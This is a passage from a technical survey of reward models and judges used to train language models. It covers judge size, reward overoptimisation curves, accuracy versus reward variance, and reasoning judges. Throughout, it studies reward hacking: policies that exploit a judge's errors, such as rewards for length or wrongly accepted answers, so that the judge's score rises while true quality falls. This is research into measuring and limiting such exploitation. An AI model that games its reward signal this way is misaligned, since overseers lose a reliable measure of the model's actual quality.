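| GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 |

With four answers per prompt, the policy gained an average of 2.1 points on the four reasoning tests when trained against the smaller reward model and 3.7 when trained against the larger one. Using sixteen answers raised the gain from the smaller model only to 3.0. The policies trained against the larger model did slightly worse on MMLU and clearly worse on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted the noise in the preference data. They did not test this, but it is plausible because labels for mathematics and code are mostly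 right or wrong, while people often disagree about which chat answer is better.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (NVIDIA, 2025) found the opposite for chat. When a 7B policy was trained against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the largest reward model led to the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, with scoring adjusted for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B reward model on the 2025 AIME, while coding results differed by less than 1%. The 7B reward model gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the policy learned to write them. ArenaHard's style adjustment would expose this fault because it separates substance from style. The training data behind the two chat results also differed, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they rule out any simple rule that larger reward models don't help with matters of taste.

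Hou and colleagues also tested policies of different sizes. With the 32B judge, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a policy of about 200B. Large policies start from higher scores and have less room to improve, so the drop may have little to do with the judge. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from the same reward model, but they did not overoptimise more.

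In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the widest grid of model sizes, training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on creative writing against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained the smaller judges to copy the gold judge's verdicts.

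The team trained the policy with an online form of DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories and trains on the small judge's choice between them. The gold judge compares stories from different stages of training, and an Elo rating summarises its verdicts. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Some of the judges answered only "A" or "B". When these judges trained a 4B policy, the average Elo rating over each run's five best stages was 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. Making the judge larger than the policy therefore still helped a lot, since the gap between 1,467 and 1,630 corresponds to the higher-rated policy winning 72% of comparisons. Doubling the policy to 8B while keeping the 4B judge raised the rating to 1,645, about as much as enlarging the judge to 14B. A fit to all the runs gives a gain of 136 Elo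 points per doubling of the judge's size and 176 per doubling of the policy's.

Each configuration had only one run, and every model, including the gold judge, came from the Qwen3 family. The advantage of larger Qwen3 judges may partly be that they better reproduce the preferences of a still larger Qwen3 model.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues also trained reasoning judges. At every size, these agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, though only five of the eight differences were clearly above zero.

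In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

Training a single judge for longer had a similar effect. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

This comparison calls for caution because it mixes the format of the verdict with the training method. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning. The gold judge was also answer-only, so it may favour policies trained by answer-only judges. When a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best stages of two matched settings, it preferred those from the answer-only runs in only 42 of 80 cases. The stories weren't obviously good, either. In the run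 where both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's peak began with the same line.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on factuality, relevance and completeness. They trained small T5 models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models saved at many points during their own training. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 64% to 77% on factuality, 49% to 69% on relevance and 44% to 70% on completeness.

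The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Chen and colleagues measured the policies with three other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best of the reward models they were testing. They also picked the best result from a grid of many checkpoints and training lengths. If the results are noisy, the best one will usually not come from the most accurate reward model, even if accuracy helps on average. And since all the reward models had the same architecture and size, the study can't show whether a smaller one would do better.

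### Why a judge must also spread its scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical result to give the puzzle a firmer basis. It points out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy training also depends on how far apart they are. The paper defines *reward variance* as the variance of a judge's scores over the answers the current policy is likely to write to a prompt.

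Consider the simplest possible policy, which has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. Leaving out the KL penalty, exact policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every update is tiny.

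Suppose the policy writes four answers with equal probability, and two invented judges score them as follows.

| True quality | Accurate judge | Spread-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

The accurate judge orders all six pairs correctly. The spread-out judge ranks the best answer first but gets the three pairs among the other answers wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Yet it pushes the policy towards the best answer 40 times as strongly as the accurate judge does, and the policy's average true quality initially rises 16 times as fast.

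Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any given improvement, training time is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that, for the simple kind of policy above, training with a perfectly accurate judge can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

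These statements are about how quickly the policy improves. With enough training steps, the accurate judge in the example would bring the policy to the right answer too. But developers train for a limited time, and Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever the policy had moved too far from its starting point.

Multiplying all the accurate judge's scores by 40 would also solve the problem in the example, so Razin and colleagues put judges on a common scale before comparing them in experiments. On that scale, the important difference is how widely a judge spreads its scores for the answers this particular policy writes. A small judge might easily separate bad answers from decent ones but hardly tell decent answers from excellent ones. A weak policy that writes both bad and decent answers would learn quickly from this judge, while a strong policy would get almost the same score for everything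 it wrote and learn slowly. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best judge for one policy may be a poor one for another. It also means that the capability gap could slow learning even without reward hacking.

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which in the example would remove the advantage of the judge whose scores are more spread out. Quality would then initially rise about twice as fast under the accurate judge. Razin and colleagues still report that their conclusions held in GRPO experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. This may be partly because GRPO also enlarges the noise in a real judge's scores.

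Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their best judges' scores varied more than those of the most accurate judges on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality.

### How all of these results can be true

Most of the conflict probably arises because the experiments raised accuracy in different ways. Hou and colleagues, NVIDIA, and Raychev and colleagues in their comparison of answer-only judges all made the network larger, and the policies mostly improved. The reversals appeared when accuracy rose for some other reason, such as longer training on the same pairs or a change in the judge's format and training method. Extra training can raise accuracy by teaching a judge features that work only on the test pairs and similar ones. A larger network may also be better at scoring unfamiliar answers, which the policy will produce once it starts to change.

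Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. Raychev and colleagues derive this for DPO. If $\Delta_\pi$ is the policy's implicit score difference between the better and the worse answer, the gradient of the loss with a wrong label differs from the gradient with the right label by

$$\nabla L_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla L_{\text{right}} = \nabla \Delta_\pi$$

This difference varies from pair to pair, and over many pairs the errors can cancel or add up. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, so both are 80% accurate. One wrongly prefers the longer answer ten times and the shorter answer ten times, so its errors roughly cancel with respect to length. The other wrongly prefers the longer answer all 20 times, so the policy learns to write more. The 7B judge in NVIDIA's experiment seems to have had a consistent bias of this kind. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a higher RewardBench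 score did not always lead to a better policy.

When two sizes of judge share a base family, data and training method, the more accurate one is a reasonable choice, especially if the policy is learning to reason. A lead of a few points on a public benchmark is weak evidence for choosing between judges built in different ways. It would be better to train a policy briefly against each and score the results with a judge from another model family.

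## How far a policy can be optimised against a small judge

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy before training the policy, but overoptimisation begins later, as the policy's answers become less like the ones used to test the judge. Gao and colleagues measured how soon this happens for judges of different sizes. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old, but much later work still builds on their curves.

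### Two curves for the gold score

The team trained the small judges on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs that the gold judge had labelled and kept 10,000 for testing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from 0.0025 times its size (3 million parameters) to 2.5 times its size (3 billion). The team also trained two smaller judges but left them out because they barely beat chance. It optimised the policy with best-of-n or with PPO without a KL penalty. To make the results comparable, it shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

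One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Given a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado. It scored this answer nearly four times as high as the sponge, but the gold judge gave it a negative score. Given 30,000, the small judge picked an answer about a pothole. The gold judge makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge.

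Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted them against the square root of the KL distance,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The square root is convenient because KL distance grows roughly with the square of a change to the policy. In the PPO runs without a penalty, it also grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes $d$ roughly proportional to training time. The gold scores followed

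$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ take different values in the two formulas. In both, a larger $a$ means more improvement for a given distance, and a larger $b$ means that the judge's errors cancel that improvement at a smaller distance.

The team tried several formulas and kept those that fitted well, so these formulas have no theoretical basis. But the best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

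### Where the gold score peaks

The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{where the gold score is } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

Halving $b$ while keeping $a$ the same therefore doubles the peak score. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a - b\log d - b$, which reaches zero at

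$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{where the gold score is } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The coefficients in this table are invented.

| Method | a | b | KL distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 nats | 0.80 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.80 | 0.10 | 16 nats | 1.60 | 64 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.15 | 55 nats | 1.11 | 403 nats |
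| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.12 | 245 nats | 1.88 | 1,808 nats |

With the worse of the two best-of-n judges, the gold score peaks when the judge chooses among about 147 answers per prompt. With the better one, it would peak at about 24 million. A developer using best-of-n with a fairly good judge will run out of computing power long before overoptimisation becomes a problem.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, and its peak score is very sensitive to $b$. In the table, reducing $b$ by a fifth raises the peak score by 69% and more than quadruples the KL distance at which it occurs. Halving $b$ would put the peak score at 11 standard deviations, which is implausible, so the formula shouldn't be trusted far outside the range of the data.

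For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every judge, and only $b$ changed, falling as the judges grew. With the same $a$, the formula gives every judge the same gold score at $d = 1$, where $\log d$ is zero. The two reinforcement learning judges in the table are only 0.04 apart at $d = 2$, but 0.44 apart at $d = 7.4$, where the worse one peaks. A short trial run can therefore make a small judge look as good as a large one, so a developer comparing them has to train long enough for the curves to separate.

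A larger judge delayed the fall without preventing it. Coste and colleagues summarise Gao's result by saying that overoptimisation persisted whatever the judge's size.

The KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy add distance without affecting its score. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the gold score against the small judge's own score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. KL distance can also differ between reinforcement learning algorithms. Hou and colleagues found that GRPO moved the policy considerably further from its starting point than PPO did, with similar final results.

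In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty raised the small judge's score at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the gold score, which depended only on that distance. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though Gao's team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much preference data the judge needs

A small judge trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although the coefficients changed less smoothly with the number of comparisons than with judge size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size performed close to chance. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

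Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. A judge that guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Larger judges did not need substantially less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold. According to a footnote, this finding contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to the set-up. The footnote refers to the data threshold, although it appears under the discussion of policy size.

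Gao and colleagues also suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. They compared the judges' losses with the gold scores of the best of 1,000 answers and found what they call weak evidence for the idea. If it holds, a developer can make up for a judge's small size by training it on more labels, which a teacher judge can supply cheaply. But these judges shared an architecture, training method and source of labels. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges but usually produced worse policies, so the idea probably doesn't extend to judges trained in different ways.

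Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the data trend that Gao and colleagues had not found. They start with a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the judge learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

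$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by the smaller of two terms, one set by the KL distance and the other by the data. Suppose $p$ is one in a thousand and there are 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 5.3, so the limit stops rising once the KL distance reaches 5.3 nats. A million comparisons would raise this to 7.6 nats, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 nats of further optimisation.

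To test this, the team used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each smaller judge then chose among up to 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the team recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of answers. For the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore hardly separates the two logarithmic forms at this size, but the evidence for the square root is clearer for the larger judges.

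The fit also casts some doubt on the 2,000-comparison threshold. Two or three of the ten training sets used for the fit had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and a flat stretch at that end would have spoiled the fit. Newer base models may learn the task from fewer examples. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the variety of prompts may explain part of the gain. They trained no policies, and tested only best-of-n and a calculation that reweights a fixed set of answers to imitate reinforcement learning.

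### What happens with a larger policy

Shrinking the judge and enlarging the policy both make the judge smaller relative to the policy, but in Gao's experiments only shrinking the judge clearly made overoptimisation worse. The team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first against a judge of 12 million parameters and then against one of 3 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between the small judge's score and the gold score, which shows how far the policy has exploited the judge, was also nearly the same for both policies.

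With the 12-million-parameter judge, the size ratio fell from 0.01 to 0.002. If the ratio itself controlled overoptimisation, a drop that large should have had a visible effect. The larger policy had also covered less KL distance after the same number of steps. One explanation the team considers is that the larger policy was mainly better at imitating the human-written answers both policies had first trained on.

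Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and describe their study of the question as brief. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. Later researchers have still relied on the finding. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of policy.

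The finding that larger policies gain less has held up better than the finding about overoptimisation. Hou and colleagues also saw gains shrink as the policy grew, up to about 200 billion parameters. But when Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy's gold rating peaked first. The 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the 1.7B and 0.6B policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run.

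The same 8B policy was still improving at around step 450 when its judge was an answer-only model of the same size, so the early peak can't be due to the size ratio alone. The early peak may not contradict Gao's result, because Raychev and colleagues measured steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL distance. If a larger policy covers more KL distance per step, it would peak after fewer steps but at the same distance. Raychev and colleagues have KL records, but some had been smoothed, and the team doesn't consider the records reliable enough to fit a curve.

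### Why random errors cannot explain the fall

In the previous section's normal model, a judge's score is the true quality plus random noise. The model explains why quality improves less than the score does, but not why quality would ever go down.

If quality $X$ and noise $Z$ both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ in that model is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

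If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. More noise makes expected quality rise more slowly with the score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded instead of normal. They conclude that the falls in quality they observed must come from less well-behaved noise or from errors that are not random.

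Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what kind of error in the judge's scores could be responsible. Errors are *light-tailed* if very large ones become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and *heavy-tailed* otherwise. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous average score by occasionally producing an answer that the judge vastly overrates. Its KL distance from the starting policy stays close to zero because it behaves as before nearly all the time, and average quality ends up no better than at the start.

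Heavy-tailed noise could therefore undo all the gains from training. To see whether real judges have such noise, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. The team concluded that the errors of Gao's judges probably depended on the quality of the answer, but allowed that OpenAI's judges might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

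Errors can depend on quality without favouring bad answers on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, it adds noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The expected quality of an answer with a score of 2 is then 0.87. At a score of 3 it is 0.45, and at a score of 4 only 0.29. Truly outstanding answers are so rare that most answers with very high scores are ordinary ones that got lucky. (The paper says that expected quality tends to 0 as the score rises further. The formula actually gives a slow recovery towards 1, but the fall in between is real.)

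A small judge could easily have this weakness, for instance if it scores terrible and superb answers reliably but not the rest. Gao and colleagues instead suspect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They take the smaller $b$ of larger judges as a sign that those judges handle unfamiliar answers better. The random part of the error affects $a$ instead, making the gold score climb more slowly than the judge's own.

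### Which errors the policy can exploit

A judge's errors can be systematic and still do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates errors by how the judge ranks a bad answer against the best one. Suppose the judge gives the best answer 0.9 and the policy's current answers average 0.5. If the judge gives a bad answer 0.95, maximising the score can lead the policy to that answer. If the judge gives it 0.7, the policy still settles on the best answer eventually, but it may first stall near the bad answer for a long time because the bad answer scores above average. If the judge gives it 0.3, training makes the bad answer less likely.

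To exploit a judge, the policy also has to find wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied how common these answers were at the start of training. With a starting share of 0.5, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, but fewer were correct. At 0.3, correctness began to fall only later. At 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose until the experiment ended. With the same judge, correctness could therefore rise steadily for one starting policy and fall immediately for another, which is another reason not to expect a fixed safe distance for each judge size.

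According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, systematic errors that the policy cannot turn into reward behave much like noise. In one case, flawed tests for programming problems inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other problems did not change, and the share of wrongly accepted answers did not grow over 800 steps.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) made a more direct comparison by adding artificial errors to the reward. At the same overall error rate, errors that depended on the policy's behaviour did substantially more damage than errors that did not. Accepting wrong answers was also much more harmful than rejecting right ones. In a separate test with real errors, removing only some of the false acceptances gave a higher final accuracy than removing every false rejection, which gave 74.8%.

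### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. On medical questions, the training score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score then climbed to 72% while the gold score declined, widening the gap from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold scores came from different questions from those used in training, which may explain part of the gap.

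Coste and colleagues reproduced Gao's results with open models, though only qualitatively. Their policy learned so slowly against the largest judge, with 1.3 billion parameters, that they doubled its training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. Comparing judges after a fixed number of steps can therefore make the larger one look better than it is, because its policy has moved less from its starting point. They also found that a KL penalty strong enough to stop overoptimisation against a single judge significantly lowered the gold score. That fits Gao's view of the penalty as a form of early stopping. Ensembles of judges and repeated retraining are the usual alternatives.

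Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide the best later evidence on the exact shape of the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO and two related methods, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the reference. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. However, a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL distance, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, and this is the form of Gao's best-of-n curve. The results therefore support using $d$ but don't show which of Gao's two formulas is right.

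In the same experiments, the 1B policy began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy was much less prone to it. In DPO the policy serves as its own judge, so a smaller policy also means a smaller judge. This could explain why the result appears to be the reverse of what Raychev and colleagues saw with reasoning judges. The 1B policy also relied more heavily on length, as one would expect of a small judge. The 7B reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* had the same weakness, while answer lengths stayed much more stable under the 72B one.

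Some runs end before quality peaks. Using an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Stopping early or using a strong penalty would have lowered quality there, so holding a policy back just because its judge is small can also be a mistake.

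None of these experiments fitted Gao's reinforcement learning curve across a range of judge sizes using current models, so a developer who wants to use it will have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from their own run, with occasional scores from a trusted gold judge. Two checkpoints are enough in principle. If the gold score is 0.692 at $d = 2$ and 0.968 at $d = 4$, the coefficients are 0.45 and 0.15, as in the table, and the predicted peak is at a KL distance of 55 nats. But if measurement error raises the second score by about 3%, to 1.00, the predicted peak moves by nearly half, to 80 nats. An early fit is therefore better for deciding when to measure again than when to stop.

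## Small judges that reason before they score

A reward model uses a fixed amount of computation to score an answer, set by its parameter count and the length of the text. A reasoning judge can use more, because each token it writes takes another pass through the network. Later tokens can build on earlier ones, so a small network can work through steps that it could not complete in a single pass. A developer limited to a small judge can therefore let it write for longer or combine several of its verdicts, though both take more computation per answer.

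### Training a judge on its own critiques

A preference dataset records which answer someone chose, but usually not the reasoning that should lead a judge to that choice. Mahan and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write its own reasoning, as critiques of answer pairs that each ended in a verdict, and compared the verdicts with the dataset's labels. Fine-tuning the model only on critiques that reached the right verdict did not improve its accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, which was 67.8% before and 67.4% after. They then used the wrong critiques too, training the model with DPO to make the right ones more likely relative to the wrong ones. This raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the same as that of an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

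Reasoning helped more on unfamiliar data. After training on mathematics, code and logic, the reasoning judge was right on 90.2% of new pairs from the same source, slightly below the reward models' 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, it scored 87.2%, while the best judge that answered without reasoning scored 70.8% and the Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than guessing.

A judge trained entirely on critiques from GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 62.6% on the original dataset and 70.5% on RewardBench, several points below judges trained on their own critiques. Using GPT-4's critiques only for the first round and the judge's own afterwards raised the scores to 71.7% and 78.3%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a small judge learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on familiar questions but writes something different on new ones. On-policy distillation addresses the same problem.

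### What voting can correct

A reasoning judge samples its critiques at random, so it may give different verdicts on the same pair. A majority vote removes some of this randomness. In the same experiments, taking 32 votes instead of one raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

Majority voting cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. Each verdict has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them, a 60% chance on another 20, and a 30% chance on the last 20. A single verdict per pair is right 72% of the time on average. Three votes per pair raise this to about 76%, and unlimited votes would raise it to 80%. The judge would then be right on all of the first 80 pairs and wrong on all of the last 20, although single verdicts would get about 6 of those 20 right.

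This limits how well votes can replace parameters in reinforcement learning, where the policy exploits the judge's consistent errors.

### DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested how far votes can replace model size. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a family of reasoning judges for general requests. The main model has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2. It reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes criteria suited to that prompt, critiques the answers against them and scores each from 1 to 10.

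The team had the judge learn to write its own criteria because good criteria improved judging and poor ones did not. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without written criteria and 75.9% with criteria it had written itself. When it used only those of its criteria that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8%.

Training had two stages. In the first, an older DeepSeek model wrote three critiques for each item in a preference dataset. The team discarded critiques that gave the top score to the wrong answer. It also discarded items on which all three critiques were right, since those items were too easy to teach much. For some items, the team also showed the DeepSeek model the correct choice and asked for a critique that reached it. These critiques sometimes skipped the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks.

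In the second stage, the judge trained with GRPO on its own critiques. It received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The team needed a fairly strong KL penalty, because the judge collapsed on some kinds of question when the penalty was weak.

DeepSeek combines several critiques by adding up their scores, which also breaks most ties. It shuffles the answers before each critique so that their order does not favour any of them. It also trained a second model of 27 billion parameters, a *meta reward model*, to estimate whether a critique is correct. In the filtered version, only the half of the critiques that this model rates highest count towards the total.

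The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Training | Critiques per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | First stage | 1 | 84.5% |
| 27B | Both stages | 1 | 86.0% |
| 27B | Both stages | 8 | 87.7% |
| 27B | Both stages | 32 | 88.5% |
| 27B with filter | Both stages | 8 | 89.8% |
| 27B with filter | Both stages | 32 | 90.4% |
| 236B | First stage, less data | 1 | 85.3% |
| 671B | First stage, less data | 1 | 88.4% |

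With 32 votes, the 27B judge matched one 25 times its size, and with the filter it did better using only eight votes. DeepSeek concludes that extra computation during judging can help more than extra parameters.

However, the comparison is skewed in the small judge's favour. The two largest judges had no reinforcement learning and trained on 50,000 selected critiques, whereas the 27B judge trained on 186,000 and a large set of general instructions. After the first stage alone, the 27B judge was 3.9 points behind the 671B judge despite having more data. The team also did not report the 671B judge's score with voting.

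Voting over several critiques from the 27B judge takes less memory than generating one critique with the 671B judge, but more computation. At two bytes per parameter, the 27B judge takes up 54 gigabytes and the 671B judge about 1,340. But the 671B judge is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. If all critiques are equally long, writing eight with the 27B judge takes nearly six times as many operations as writing one with the 671B judge, and writing 32 takes about 23 times as many. The filter is a second 27B model, so it doubles the memory and adds more computation. A team short of memory may accept the extra computation, especially since it can generate the critiques in parallel and so wait little longer for a score.

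Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 67.9% with a single randomly sampled critique and 71.0% with a vote over 32. But a single critique written by taking the most probable token each time already reached 69.9%. About two of the three points gained by voting therefore only made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling.

On questions with a definite right answer, voting over more critiques helped very little. The 27B judge scored 59.8% with one critique and 60.4% with 32, while a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same base model scored 66.7%. The judge scored 91.6% when it was given the correct answer as a reference. As in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the judge mainly lacked knowledge, which voting cannot add. The Bradley-Terry model was much worse at judging harmlessness, scoring 51.0% on pairs compared with 76.1% for the reasoning judge.

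DeepSeek did not train a policy against any of these judges, so the results show only that votes can replace model size on benchmarks for some kinds of question.

### One long critique or many short ones

A developer can also use the extra tokens for a single longer critique. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 8-billion-parameter judges trained on 6,000 preference pairs. For the long version, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote ten chains of reasoning for each pair, and the team kept the longest one that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned the judge on these chains, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

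On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, the results were as follows.

| Judge | Average tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 0 | 68.3% |
| Short critique | 401 | 67.5% |
| Sixteen short critiques, majority vote | 6,341 | 68.6% |
| One long critique, before reinforcement learning | 3,229 | 75.2% |
| One long critique, after reinforcement learning | 1,799 | 75.1% |

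The long critique was 6.5 points more accurate than the vote among sixteen short ones, and it used less than a third as many tokens. The difference was largest in mathematics, at 12 points. This may be because the short critiques stop before the judge has checked the work, so all sixteen have the same omission. Reinforcement learning nearly halved the length of the long critiques without changing their accuracy.

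The policies trained against these judges were much closer in performance. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a reference model, and the win rates were adjusted for length. Policies trained with long critiques won 31.6% and 31.9% of comparisons, depending on the form of the verdict, and policies trained with four short critiques per pair won 31.7% and 31.9%. Without the adjustment, the best long-critique policy led by six points, but its answers were longer. The training prompts were fairly easy, and on that dataset the two kinds of judge were almost equally accurate, at 65.0% and 64.4%. A developer should therefore check that longer reasoning improves accuracy on the policy's own task before spending the extra compute.

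### Meta's test of reasoning judges in training

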